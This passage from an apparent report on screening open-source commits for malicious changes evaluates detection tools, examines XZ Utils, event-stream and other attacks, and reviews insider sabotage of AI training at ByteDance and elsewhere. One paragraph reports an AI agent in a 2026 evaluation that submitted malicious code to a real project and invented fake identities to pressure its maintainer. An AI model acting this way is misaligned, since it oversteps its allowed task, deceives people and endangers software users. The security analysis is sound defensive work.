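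The graph method was better at telling malicious commits from harmless ones. Its training on other projects helped it find the malicious commit in both five-commit repositories without a false alarm. But in the three repositories with 7, 15 and 35 commits, it flagged at least half of the harmless commits. It also flagged six single-commit repositories that contained malware. The test included no clean single-commit repositories, so it is unclear whether the method recognised the malware or would flag almost any first commit.

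The small repositories also put the older tools at a disadvantage. The detector by Goyal and colleagues cannot assess a project's first commit, so it could not catch six of the cases. Anomalicious was meant for projects with at least five commits.

The eight larger repositories, with between 91 and 2,295 commits each, are a better guide to how screening would do in a working project. The graph method found four of their eight malicious commits, the rewritten rules found two, and Goyal and colleagues' detector found one. With so small a sample, the graph method's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84% (95% confidence interval).

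### The failed replication on event-stream

Seven repositories seem to have been in both tests. The rewritten Anomalicious rules gave the same result as the original tool on six of them, with two finds and four misses. The seventh was event-stream, which the original found and the rewritten version missed.

| Method | Harmless event-stream commits flagged | Malicious commit found? |
|---|---|---|
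| Anomalicious, original | 10 | Yes |
| Anomalicious rules, rewritten | about 44 | No |
| Goyal and colleagues' detector | about 32 | No |
| Graph method | about 3 | Yes |

The choice of thresholds is one likely cause of the miss, though this is an inference. Ganz and colleagues chose theirs to flag as few commits as possible while still flagging at least one. Gonzalez and colleagues had a similar aim in their npm experiment, and their threshold there would have missed the event-stream commit.

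But a stricter threshold should also have produced fewer alerts, and the rewritten version raised about four times as many false alarms as the original, so some of the rules must have worked differently too. Merge commits may partly explain this. Gonzalez and colleagues left them out and counted 291 commits in event-stream, while Ganz and colleagues counted 322. If the extra 31 were merges, the rewritten rules may have flagged many of them, and including them would have shifted the averages that the outlier rule depends on.

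It is hard to investigate further without the original code. The graph method is also hard to check. Kokkonis and colleagues wanted to compare it with their own detector, but they could not get the graph method's undocumented code to run on a modern system, and its developers did not reply to them. Both successes on event-stream therefore rest on reports by the tools' own developers.

### One malicious commit in 10,000

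In the test by Ganz and colleagues, about one commit in 350 was malicious. A real project would normally have far fewer, and most projects have none. Suppose that the figure is one in 10,000. Precision is then

precision = p·t ÷ (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of commits that are malicious (here 0.0001), t is the share of malicious commits that the tool catches, and f is its false-positive rate. For the graph method, t is 15/19, or 79%. Among 10,000 commits it would catch 0.79 malicious ones on average and raise 9,999 × 0.0070, or about 70, false alarms.

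| Method and false-positive rate | Expected catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph method, 0.70% as published | 0.79 | 70 | 1.1% |
| Graph method, 2.3% from the individual results | 0.79 | about 230 | 0.3% |
| Rewritten rules, 3.96% as published | 0.26 | 396 | 0.07% |
| Rewritten rules, 7.8% from the individual results | 0.26 | about 780 | 0.03% |

Even at the published rates, a reviewer would read about 90 alerts for each malicious commit the graph method found, and about 1,500 for each one the rewritten rules found. Catching every malicious commit would raise the graph method's precision only from 1.1% to 1.4%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of its alerts to be correct.

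Whether this false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how fast commits arrive. At its published rate, the graph method would raise about one alert a month on a project that takes five years to accumulate 10,000 commits, which seems manageable. A large company can make that many commits in a week, and its reviewers would probably learn to ignore 70 alerts a week if almost all of them were false.

### Does screening pay for itself?

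Ganz and colleagues argue that screening can be worthwhile even with many false alarms, and offer a simple cost model. Let r be the cost of reviewing one commit and d the cost of a malicious commit that gets through. A project that screens its commits pays for reviewing each alert and for each miss:

cost = r × alerts + d × misses

Reviewing every commit costs r per commit, and reviewing none costs d per malicious commit. Screening costs less than reviewing everything if r/d is greater than the share of unflagged commits that are malicious, and less than reviewing nothing if r/d is less than the tool's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct). In the test, the graph method missed four malicious commits among the 6,594 it did not flag, and 15 of its 62 alerts were correct. By these counts, it is the best of the three options when r/d is between 0.06% and about 24%.

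As an example, they suppose that a review takes two hours at $25 an hour, and that a breach costs $1,400, a figure based on an average for British businesses. Then r/d is 50/1,400, or 3.57%, which is well within the range. It is above the upper limits for the rewritten Anomalicious rules (1.87%) and Goyal and colleagues' detector (0.64%), so on these assumptions a project would do better to review nothing than to use either.

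The assumed cost of a breach is very low. It is an average across businesses, which presumably includes many trivial incidents, while a backdoor in a popular package can harm everyone who installs it. The event-stream payload sought the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin, an amount worth several hundred thousand dollars at the time. Using the paper's counts and a cost of $50 per review, reviewing every commit becomes cheaper than the graph method once a missed malicious commit costs more than about $82,000, so a project with that much at stake should review every commit instead of screening.

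However, those counts come from a sample with an unusually high share of malicious commits. If one commit in 10,000 is malicious and the published rates hold, screening is the cheapest option when a missed malicious commit costs between about $4,500 and $2.4 million. The lower limit rises to about $15,000 if the false-positive rate is 2.3%. Screening could therefore make sense for a valuable project where attacks are rare. The worked example does not show this, because it uses a cost of $1,400 per breach, and reviewing nothing would be cheapest at that cost if one commit in 10,000 were malicious.

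The model also assumes that a reviewer recognises every malicious commit a tool flags. A reviewer of the event-stream commit would have found only harmless code, and the project could have spent time on the review and still suffered the breach.

### Newer evaluations

Recent studies of commit screening often report better numbers, but not all of them measure attack detection. Soveizi and colleagues tested only how well methods find unusual commits. Their best method, isolation forest, had F1 scores between 0.62 and 1.00 on five projects. F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is a perfect score. On Tfjs, apparently a machine learning library, the method scored 0.74.

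These scores measure agreement with a list of commits labelled as anomalous, and the paper does not explain who labelled them or how. The perfect score came from D3, a project with 321 commits, where flagging 1% means flagging about three. One anomaly the researchers describe, in the database Cassandra, was a commit of about 25,000 lines that introduced a testing tool. It was unusual, but nothing suggests it was harmful. When they surveyed 15 IT professionals, 14 considered the number of changed lines a sign of an anomalous commit. A tool built to match that intuition would be good at finding big commits, but the commit that compromised event-stream changed four files.

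*Beneath the Mask* covers a real attack, but its two searches of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects pick out people instead of commits. The first search, for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review, narrowed 1,996 people to four. The second, for people who had made a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history, also ended with four. Each list contained the XZ Utils attacker and three harmless contributors. One harmless contributor on both lists had recently taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person.

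One correct name in four is far better precision than any commit detector would achieve at realistic rates of malicious commits, partly because a project has far fewer contributors than commits. But the criteria came from the XZ Utils attack itself, and the thresholds were chosen after seeing the first results, so the attacker was very likely to appear. The searches found no new attackers.

Kokkonis and colleagues ran the most careful recent test on malicious commits, but their tool, Lily, does not use metadata. It runs the program for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs and raises an alarm if the new version requests a combination of operating system services that is both new and unusual for that program. The researchers ran Lily 20 times on each of 13 backdoored commits and 432 safe ones. It detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on the backdoored commits and raised a false alarm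 in 0.2% of runs on the safe ones.

With one malicious commit in 10,000, these rates would give about 20 false alarms and a precision of roughly 4%, a few times higher than the graph method's at its published rate. However, ten of the 13 backdoors were synthetic, and the tool only works on programs it can run and test in this way. It would probably have found nothing in event-stream's September commit, because flatmap-stream was still harmless.

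Software security practitioners at an industry meeting in September 2024 saw no reliable automated way to detect malicious commits and relied on human review, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025). One compared the task to the halting problem, determining whether any given program will ever stop, which has been proven to have no general solution. The comparison rules out a perfect detector, but an imperfect one could still be useful. A year later, *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) still described detection as a mix of human judgment and imperfect rules of thumb.

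The lowest published false-positive rate comes from Datadog, a software monitoring company that sells its detector. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the company's system in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, using a language model to read the changed code along with details such as the author and the type of repository. Early versions had a false-positive rate of more than 10%. After six months of adjustments, the team put it at 0.03%, which would be about three false alarms a week. If one pull request in 10,000 were malicious, more than a fifth of the alerts would be correct.

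The 0.03% needs some caution because the team reports it for a test set of hundreds of pull requests, where a single false alarm would be more than 0.1%. It may come from the months in which the system also ran on Datadog's own code, but the article does not give the number of harmless changes behind the figure. A later article, *From single pull requests to full software packages*, reports that a second stage of review cut the false positives on 690 test changes from 17 to none. That is a real improvement, but with a sample of 690, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, or some 40 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume.

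In the newer version, a cheap model first scans the code of every change and flags anything suspicious. A stronger model then investigates the flagged changes and can look up the author's account and past contributions. In one attack, the first model detected a command hidden in a file name, and the second found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers. Anomalicious would have had only the evidence about the author.

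## Does it catch people the project already trusts?

Metadata screening seems to catch intruders more often than insiders, although the evidence comes from a handful of cases. An intruder has to use either a stolen account, where the commits can differ from the owner's usual ones, or a new account with no history, and either can stand out in the commit record. An insider's commits may not stand out, because the insider may be the person who normally makes such changes.

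### Five insiders and three break-ins

Ganz and colleagues did not separate insiders from outsiders in their results, but it is fairly clear who made each malicious change in the eight larger repositories they tested.

People in charge of the projects carried out five of the attacks, including the one on event-stream. Ganz and colleagues write that the maintainer planted the backdoor on purpose in minimap and in The Great Suspender, an extension for the Chrome browser. They do not say who sabotaged the npm packages colors.js and node-ipc, but each package's own author did it, and neither made much effort to hide it. In January 2022 the author of colors.js, which adds colour to text, put an endless loop into it. Two months later the author of node-ipc, which lets programs exchange messages, released a version that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus.

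The other three were break-ins. The PHP backdoor came from someone posing as a maintainer. In June 2018, intruders got into the GitHub account of the Linux distribution Gentoo and added destructive code to its main repository and its copy of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

| Repository | Who made the change | Anomalicious rules, rewritten | Goyal and colleagues' detector | Graph method |
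|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimap | Maintainer | Missed | Found | Missed |
| The Great Suspender | Maintainer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| node-ipc | Maintainer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| colors.js | Maintainer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| event-stream | New maintainer | Missed | Missed | Found |
| PHP | Intruder | Found | Missed | Found |
| Gentoo | Intruder | Missed | Missed | Found |
| systemd (Gentoo's copy) | Intruder | Found | Missed | Found |

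The rewritten Anomalicious rules caught two of the three break-ins but none of the five insiders. The graph method caught all three break-ins and one of the insiders.

This sample is very small, and effectively smaller because the same attack compromised both Gentoo repositories. If the graph method's four finds had been spread at random among the eight repositories, they would have included all three break-ins about one time in 14.

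The comparison is also uneven. PHP and Gentoo are so large that Ganz and colleagues used only a month of PHP's history and five days of Gentoo's, which gave the methods a much shorter baseline for the break-ins than for most of the insiders. The rewritten rules also flagged a quarter of the harmless commits in PHP, so they could easily have caught the backdoor there by luck.

Still, the pattern fits how the graph method learned. The network became very good at spotting training fakes that paired a commit with the wrong developer, but none of the fakes represented a maintainer doing harm under their own name. Ganz and colleagues explain two of the misses in much the same way: the maintainers of minimap and The Great Suspender had planted the backdoors themselves, so the network had little basis for flagging the author. The one insider it caught, right9ctrl, had been a maintainer for only a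 few days.

The detector by Goyal and colleagues caught the minimap commit because it changed JavaScript files and a style sheet together, which rarely happened in that project. The style sheet was for the advertising pop-up. This clue doesn't depend on who made the commit, so it can catch a trusted maintainer too. But the detector also flagged about 350 harmless commits in minimap, so a reviewer would have had to sort through many false alarms to find this one.

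### How a trust label changes the score

Anomalicious counts a trusted author as a rule that the commit did not break, which lowers the commit's score. With six rules counted and a threshold of 0.33, the tool flags a trusted author's commit only if it breaks two of the other rules, compared with one for an untrusted author.

In the original test by Gonzalez and colleagues, the tool caught both malicious commits by contributors it labelled untrusted, but only six of the 13 by contributors it labelled trusted. Six of the seven commits it missed had changed sensitive files, so with six rules counted, the tool would have flagged them if it had also labelled their contributors untrusted. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the tool needs more factors to identify malicious commits by a project's main contributors.

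Most of these trusted authors were not insiders. Octopus Scanner infects a developer's computer and copies itself into the developer's projects, and the developer then commits it without knowing. The tool was probably correct to treat the developer as trusted, but that didn't mean the commit was safe.

In one infected repository, the tool also flagged two commits that removed the malware, partly because it classified their authors as untrusted. Those contributors had made only a few commits, all on the same day.

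### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, largely alone. A backdoor found in XZ Utils in March 2024 would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on other people's servers without logging in. It worked by interfering with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to control servers remotely.

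The attacker used the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the project's commits, mailing list and GitHub records. Jia Tan's first proposed change, on 29 October 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. Over the following months, Jia Tan reviewed other people's code reasonably well and began to contribute regularly.

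In spring 2022, other accounts, probably fake, began to complain on the mailing list about the project's slow pace and to press Collin to add a maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Collin replied that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. By December 2022 Jia Tan had set up the project's new home on GitHub, published a release and started merging changes without anyone else's review.

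In 2023 Jia Tan did most of the maintenance, including a lot of dull but badly needed work such as answering questions, correcting documentation and updating translations. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of program code.

The first malicious commit came on 22 January 2024, more than two years after the first proposed change. Jia Tan released the backdoor in version 5.6.0 on 24 February. The main part of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test files. Projects like XZ Utils need odd and damaged compressed files for testing, so new ones were unremarkable. As with event-stream, the repository did not contain the whole attack, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release packages that Jia Tan uploaded by hand.

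*Beneath the Mask* attributes about 17% of the project's 2,854 commits, or roughly 500, to Jia Tan. Only eight were malicious, so more than 98% of Jia Tan's commits were apparently harmless, and many of those are still in the code. To find the eight, Collin had to review almost three years of contributions.

As with event-stream, a side effect exposed the backdoor. In early March it caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, but Jia Tan published a supposed fix, and a new release followed on 9 March. Later that month Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. He was not a security researcher and at first took this for a performance problem. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on 28 March. At that point only test versions of the major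 Linux distributions included it, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

Anomalicious would almost certainly have labelled Jia Tan trusted. By January 2024 the GitHub account was three years old and had made hundreds of commits to the project over two years. The disguised test files ended in .xz and .lzma, which are not on the tool's default list of sensitive files. The commits may have broken other rules, but Jia Tan's history would have counted in their favour.

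An automated trust check helped the attacker. Google's OSS-Fuzz is a free service that looks for errors in important open-source programs by running them on unusual inputs. Its bot marked a proposed change to a project's test settings as ready to merge if the author was a listed contact for the project and had contributed to it before. Jia Tan was a maintainer of XZ Utils and met both conditions, so the bot applied its rule correctly. Lins and colleagues describe how OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted a change that switched off a feature of XZ Utils during testing. The change contained nothing malicious and had a plausible technical reason, but the backdoor later relied on that feature.

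### What the contribution record showed in hindsight

The two searches in *Beneath the Mask* picked out Jia Tan and, between them, five innocent people. One of the five, the new maintainer of the text-search library PCRE2, looked more suspicious than Jia Tan on most of the measures the searches used.

| Measure | Jia Tan | PCRE2 maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first commit to first unreviewed merge of own work | 10 months | 2 months |
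| Unreviewed merges of own work | 24 | 43 |
| Share of the project's commits | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of the project's history spent contributing | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| Commit share divided by history share | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Information from outside the commit record cleared the five. The PCRE2 maintainer had met the previous maintainer in person and worked for a large technology company. Two others used company email addresses that matched the project maintainer's or appeared on the project's list of maintainers. One had contributed for years under an address that GitHub did not link to their current account, which made them look like a new contributor.

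Checking such things for a handful of people would not take long. But in 2023 the same check might have cleared Jia Tan too, if the investigator had asked Collin, the obvious person to ask. In March of that year, when Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to change the main contact for XZ Utils, Collin confirmed that Jia Tan was an official co-maintainer.

The first search could in principle have given an early warning. Jia Tan first merged an unreviewed change in December 2022, 13 months before the first malicious commit. An investigator at that time would have found no malicious code in XZ Utils. The only odd thing on record was a November 2021 change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less secure version. Its maintainers had accepted the change without noticing this, and Lins and colleagues are unsure whether it was related to the later attack.

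A larger search would also flag more innocent people. The first search flagged three innocent contributors among 1,996, or about 0.15%. At that rate, a search of a million contributors would flag around 1,500 innocent people, and presumably very few attackers. *Beneath the Mask* warns investigators not to presume bad intent and notes that people have legitimate reasons to use an alias or leave few traces online.

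Przymus and Durieux are more doubtful that such patterns can separate attackers from volunteers. In retrospect, they find the rapid change in Jia Tan's apparent expertise suspicious, along with the amount of time one person gave the project. But enthusiastic and skilled newcomers show the same patterns, and a maintainer who treats them all as suspects will drive some of them away. Most of the people who interacted with XZ Utils on GitHub during the attack also had older accounts and credible histories, so Jia Tan was not surrounded by obviously fake accounts that might have drawn attention.

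One proposal is for projects to credit automated changes to the tool that produced them instead of to the person who ran it. Jia Tan seems to have used grammar checkers and translation software to find easy contributions, which added to Jia Tan's standing. Crediting the tool would make a contribution record harder to inflate, but an attacker who did the work by hand, or didn't disclose using a tool, would still get the credit.

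### Should a project trust anyone's commits?

Since the XZ Utils attack, malicious commits have been a regular topic at closed meetings held by the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a group of US university researchers. The centre publishes reports of what participants said without naming them. Each meeting had 12 to 18 people, so the reports are useful for their arguments but can't show how common a view is.

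In September 2024, participants from nine companies discussed reputation as a possible warning signal. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, they saw two problems with it. New developers and new projects lack a reputation for innocent reasons, and someone else may be using a trusted developer's account.

Six months later, one participant described a "zero trust" policy, under which the company assumes that any commit could be malicious, whoever wrote it, and others agreed (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*). Another participant argued that a single commit reveals little about intent and that a person's commits over time reveal more. Most metadata screening relies on this idea, but it would have worked badly on XZ Utils, where two years of commits would mostly have reassured anyone who looked. Participants also identified build scripts, which turn source code into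 a finished program, as a place where "everyone has blind spots".

Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* that officials from six US government agencies disagreed in July 2025 about how far to trust open-source software. Some wanted zero trust and said that certain organisations now check the identity of every open-source maintainer, since fake accounts are otherwise easy to create. Others preferred partial trust. They pointed out that buyers of commercial software know who the vendor is but cannot see how it develops the software, whereas open-source development is visible but the people may be anonymous. On this view, a public record of good work can partly make up for not knowing someone's name.

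XZ Utils is a strong argument against relying on that public record. But checking identities would not necessarily be enough, because people can steal an identity or bribe its owner, as Lins and colleagues note. The developers who sabotaged colors.js and node-ipc were also known to their projects.

Zero trust avoids these problems by making the author irrelevant, but then someone has to check every change. One government participant doubted that this happens and said that in practice nobody is looking, in response to the old open-source saying that every bug is easy to find with enough people looking. Participants in 2024 said that requiring a second person to approve each commit does not work for packages with only one or two active maintainers, such as event-stream and XZ Utils. A company with a large engineering staff has enough people to do this.

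A screening tool could adopt a mild form of zero trust by leaving the author's standing out of the score. For the event-stream commit, this would presumably have raised the score from 33% (two of six rules broken) to 40% (two of five). But it would also raise the scores of harmless commits by regular contributors, which make up the great majority of commits in most projects, so the tool would catch more insiders only by raising more false alarms.

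### Newcomers and stolen accounts

A reasonable defence of trust labels is that they are meant to catch malicious newcomers and stolen accounts, not patient insiders. Most attackers will not spend two years translating error messages to earn a project's trust.

This seems right for newcomers. The malicious commit in Gentoo's copy of systemd came from someone who had never committed to that repository before. It was described as a fix to a setup script, but the script deleted the home directory of any developer who ran it. Both the graph method and the rewritten Anomalicious rules caught the commit. A tool running at the time of the event-stream attack would also have treated right9ctrl's newness as a sign of risk.

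In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a hacking challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In October AISI published a further investigation into why the model did this.

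The unsanctioned activity lasted four days, so the fake identities had little time to build up a history, and a label based on account age and past commits would probably have marked them as untrusted. Such a label may work less well against future attacks. Much of the effort in the XZ Utils attack went into routine contributions, and Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could produce believable ones much more easily. An attacker could then run a few hundred accounts and wait until they had enough history to be marked as trusted.

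The defence is weaker for stolen accounts, because the thief has the owner's trusted status. Lins and colleagues write that anyone who obtains a maintainer's credentials can create as many trusted commits as they like, and that only the maintainer could notice. A tool that lowers a commit's score because its author is trusted therefore makes this kind of attack slightly harder to detect.

Comparing a commit with the account owner's habits can help detect a stolen account. The 6 a.m. PHP commit, for example, looked out of place because the owner usually committed in the evening. Unlike a trust label, this comparison depends on how the person normally works, not on how long they have been around. It improves as the owner's history grows, so the accounts a thief would most like to steal also have the most detailed profiles, but it is of little use when the owner is the attacker.

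Trust labels are less useful for employees than for volunteers. An employer has checked its engineers' identities and can dismiss or sue them, which ought to deter some attacks. Lins and colleagues consider this protection fairly weak, because an attacker can make the damage look like an honest mistake. In a repository open only to a company's staff, most authors soon have established accounts and a steady record of commits. Some will be new, like the ByteDance intern accused of interfering with model training in 2024, but so will every other recent hire. Marking nearly all the regular staff as trusted and all the new staff as suspicious therefore helps a reviewer very little.

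## Has anyone sabotaged AI training from the inside?

At least one person has admitted to interfering with a company's AI training from the inside. Tian Keyu, a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says that in 2024 he stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days. Former colleagues accuse him of nearly five months of hidden sabotage that damaged two projects. If they are right, most of the damage came from changes that no commit recorded.

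### What ByteDance confirmed

The story broke on Chinese social media in October 2024. On 19 October, ByteDance publicly confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in one of its commercial technology team's research projects. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that the company had also told the intern's university. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models.

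The social media posts had claimed that the affair involved more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and had cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The headline of Rogelberg's article puts the damage at $10 million, but the only basis for that figure is the same posts. Futurism notes that anonymous commenters disputed the company's version, and mentions rumours that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail, neither of which appears in ByteDance's account.

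Rumours posted in 2024 alleged that the intern attended meetings about the faults and pretended to know nothing about them. Former colleagues have since made much the same accusation under their own names, which gives the rumours some support.

### The lawsuit and the ruling

On 5 November 2024 ByteDance sent all its staff a notice about the case, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) quotes in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The notice alleged that in June and July the intern had written and altered code to attack the training of a team research project because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (2024) reports that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on 25 November. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000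 yuan for expenses and a public apology.

Mo and Goh of Reuters point out that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. They seem to be mistaken in describing the target as infrastructure for training large language models. ByteDance had said that its large models were unaffected, and the projects named in later accounts generated images and videos.

According to TechNode, ByteDance sued because Tian repeatedly denied involvement after the company had referred the matter to his university. Company insiders told 凤凰网 that he had blamed another intern and gone to the police to complain about false rumours. In an October 2026 podcast, Tian said he had never denied his conduct or blamed anyone else, and had gone to the police to find out who was writing about him online.

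The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays this from Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the ruling. The court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. It is unclear whether the 500,000 yuan includes the forfeited wages, since Tian says that sum equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs. He calls the award fair. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

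The court ruled on a civil case and had no criminal charge before it, so 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, reads too much into the ruling by describing the outcome as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime. Press reports of the ruling also don't say what the judges concluded about which code Tian changed and for how long, so the ruling does not settle the dispute between him and his former colleagues.

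### Two accounts of the same summer

Tian says a new intern was taking computing time from quieter members of the group and shutting down their programs. He says complaints to the group's leader achieved nothing, so he had ChatGPT write a program that stopped or froze the intern's tasks, and ran it by hand. He admits that this was wrong and compares it to fighting fire with fire. He denies touching anyone else's experiments or wanting the GPUs for himself. Asked whether his behaviour resembled the other intern's, he said it did not, because the other intern had administrator rights and was therefore acting more openly. In that remark, quoted in 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he comes close to conceding that he had no authority to stop the programs.

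Less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters. The fullest summary is in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), according to which five colleagues vouched for the statement by name. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), three did.

| | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues | Tian |
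|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June to July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| What he interfered with | A team research project | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | One intern's programs |
| How he did it | Writing and altering code | Altering a model's weights and the software on shared machines | Running a program that stopped or froze tasks |

The colleagues' statement starts with LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs. LlamaGen used T5, an existing language model, to interpret written prompts. The statement reproduces code that it says Tian committed in March to ByteDance's internal GitLab, a service for hosting repositories. The code mixed random noise into T5's weights. LlamaGen then trained badly for no obvious reason until its developers downloaded a fresh copy of T5, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

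According to the statement, the main target from April was Goku, a video generator. This time Tian allegedly edited the shared machines' installed copy of PyTorch, the software library that the training code ran on, and left the project's own code alone. The edits affected how training selected data, how strongly it adjusted the weights and how the machines communicated. They needed no commit in the project's repository because an installed library is outside it, just as the October release of flatmap-stream needed no commit in event-stream's repository.

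The alleged edits produced intermittent faults that looked like ordinary hardware or software trouble. Goku's training runs at first failed every day or two, and later failed within two or three hours. In the worst period, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. The statement says that Tian was in the group chat where they discussed the faults, attended their meetings, and adjusted his changes in response to what they were checking.

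A large team could suffer this for months without suspecting a person because training at this scale often breaks down by itself. 虎嗅 cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Goku probably had far fewer GPUs and should have failed less often, but its engineers still had many innocent explanations to check first.

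The statement also makes an allegation about Tian's own project, which was training a different image generator on more than a thousand GPUs. It says the version he let colleagues try was really PixArt, an open-source model made by others, and that the engineers who deployed it could not tell because he had given them a compiled program instead of readable code. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its article.

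The colleagues' account is more detailed than Tian's and has named witnesses. 凤凰网 looked up three of them and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. The core of the accusation also appeared before the podcast, in December 2024, when *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report urging the research community to reconsider a prize for one of Tian's papers, alleged five months of sabotage against at least two projects. However, the witnesses are hardly neutral, since they say Tian wrecked their work, and ByteDance's own notice mentions only two months, though that is still far longer than ten days.

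The motive is also disputed. The colleagues' timeline partly fits ByteDance's explanation, since the attacks allegedly moved to Goku as the company began to favour it when allocating GPUs. The explanation fits LlamaGen less well, because LlamaGen was too small to be much of a competitor.

### Did commit records expose him?

Commit records do not seem to have played a part in the discovery. On 30 July 2024, according to the colleagues' statement, a team member investigating a training fault happened to find altered PyTorch code on one machine. The team checked the login records and found that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in. Tian told the group's leader that he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that appeared to be for disrupting training, and in August the company's security department questioned him.

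A modified file, a login record and a folder of scripts led the team to Tian. The March commit to GitLab would have carried an author and a date, but it became significant only after the team suspected him. It is the only alleged change that the press accounts describe as a commit.

### A deletion and two prompt changes

Another Chinese case ended in a prison sentence. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls it Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of AI models. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a company department that made short dramas with AI. The company moved the department's data to a new server cluster and told its staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the message, but his old login still worked.

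On the afternoon of 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old servers and looked for his department's folder but did not find it. He then opened a folder belonging to the company's AI games department, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the deletion. The folder held several models for generating and rendering 3D objects, along with their training data. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes and halted the department's projects.

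Wang received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026. IT之家 does not give a motive. He was an employee but only partly an insider, since the company had withdrawn his permission without disabling his login. Commit screening would have had nothing to examine because he changed no code.

xAI has reported two unauthorised changes to its chatbot, Grok. Both were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it reads a user's message, so neither affected training. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who thought the instruction would help had added it without asking anyone. The company removed it.

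In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change had bypassed its code review for prompts, but did not say who made it or why. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

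xAI's mention of code review suggests that it normally handled prompts much like code, perhaps in a repository. If this change went through one, a detector that scores the time of day might have picked it up. But xAI did not say whether the change ever appeared as a commit, and someone who can get around the review may be able to get around the repository as well.

### Malicious machine learning packages

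Attackers have also put malicious code into popular machine learning packages. The two best-known cases appear to be the work of outsiders, but they show how harmful code can reach a company's training machines without a commit in the project's main repository.

The first involved PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package named torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own download site. Someone published a different package under the same name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Python's standard installer gave priority to the PyPI package, so people who installed the nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December may have received it instead. The PyPI package collected files and login keys from users' machines and sent them to an outside server. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

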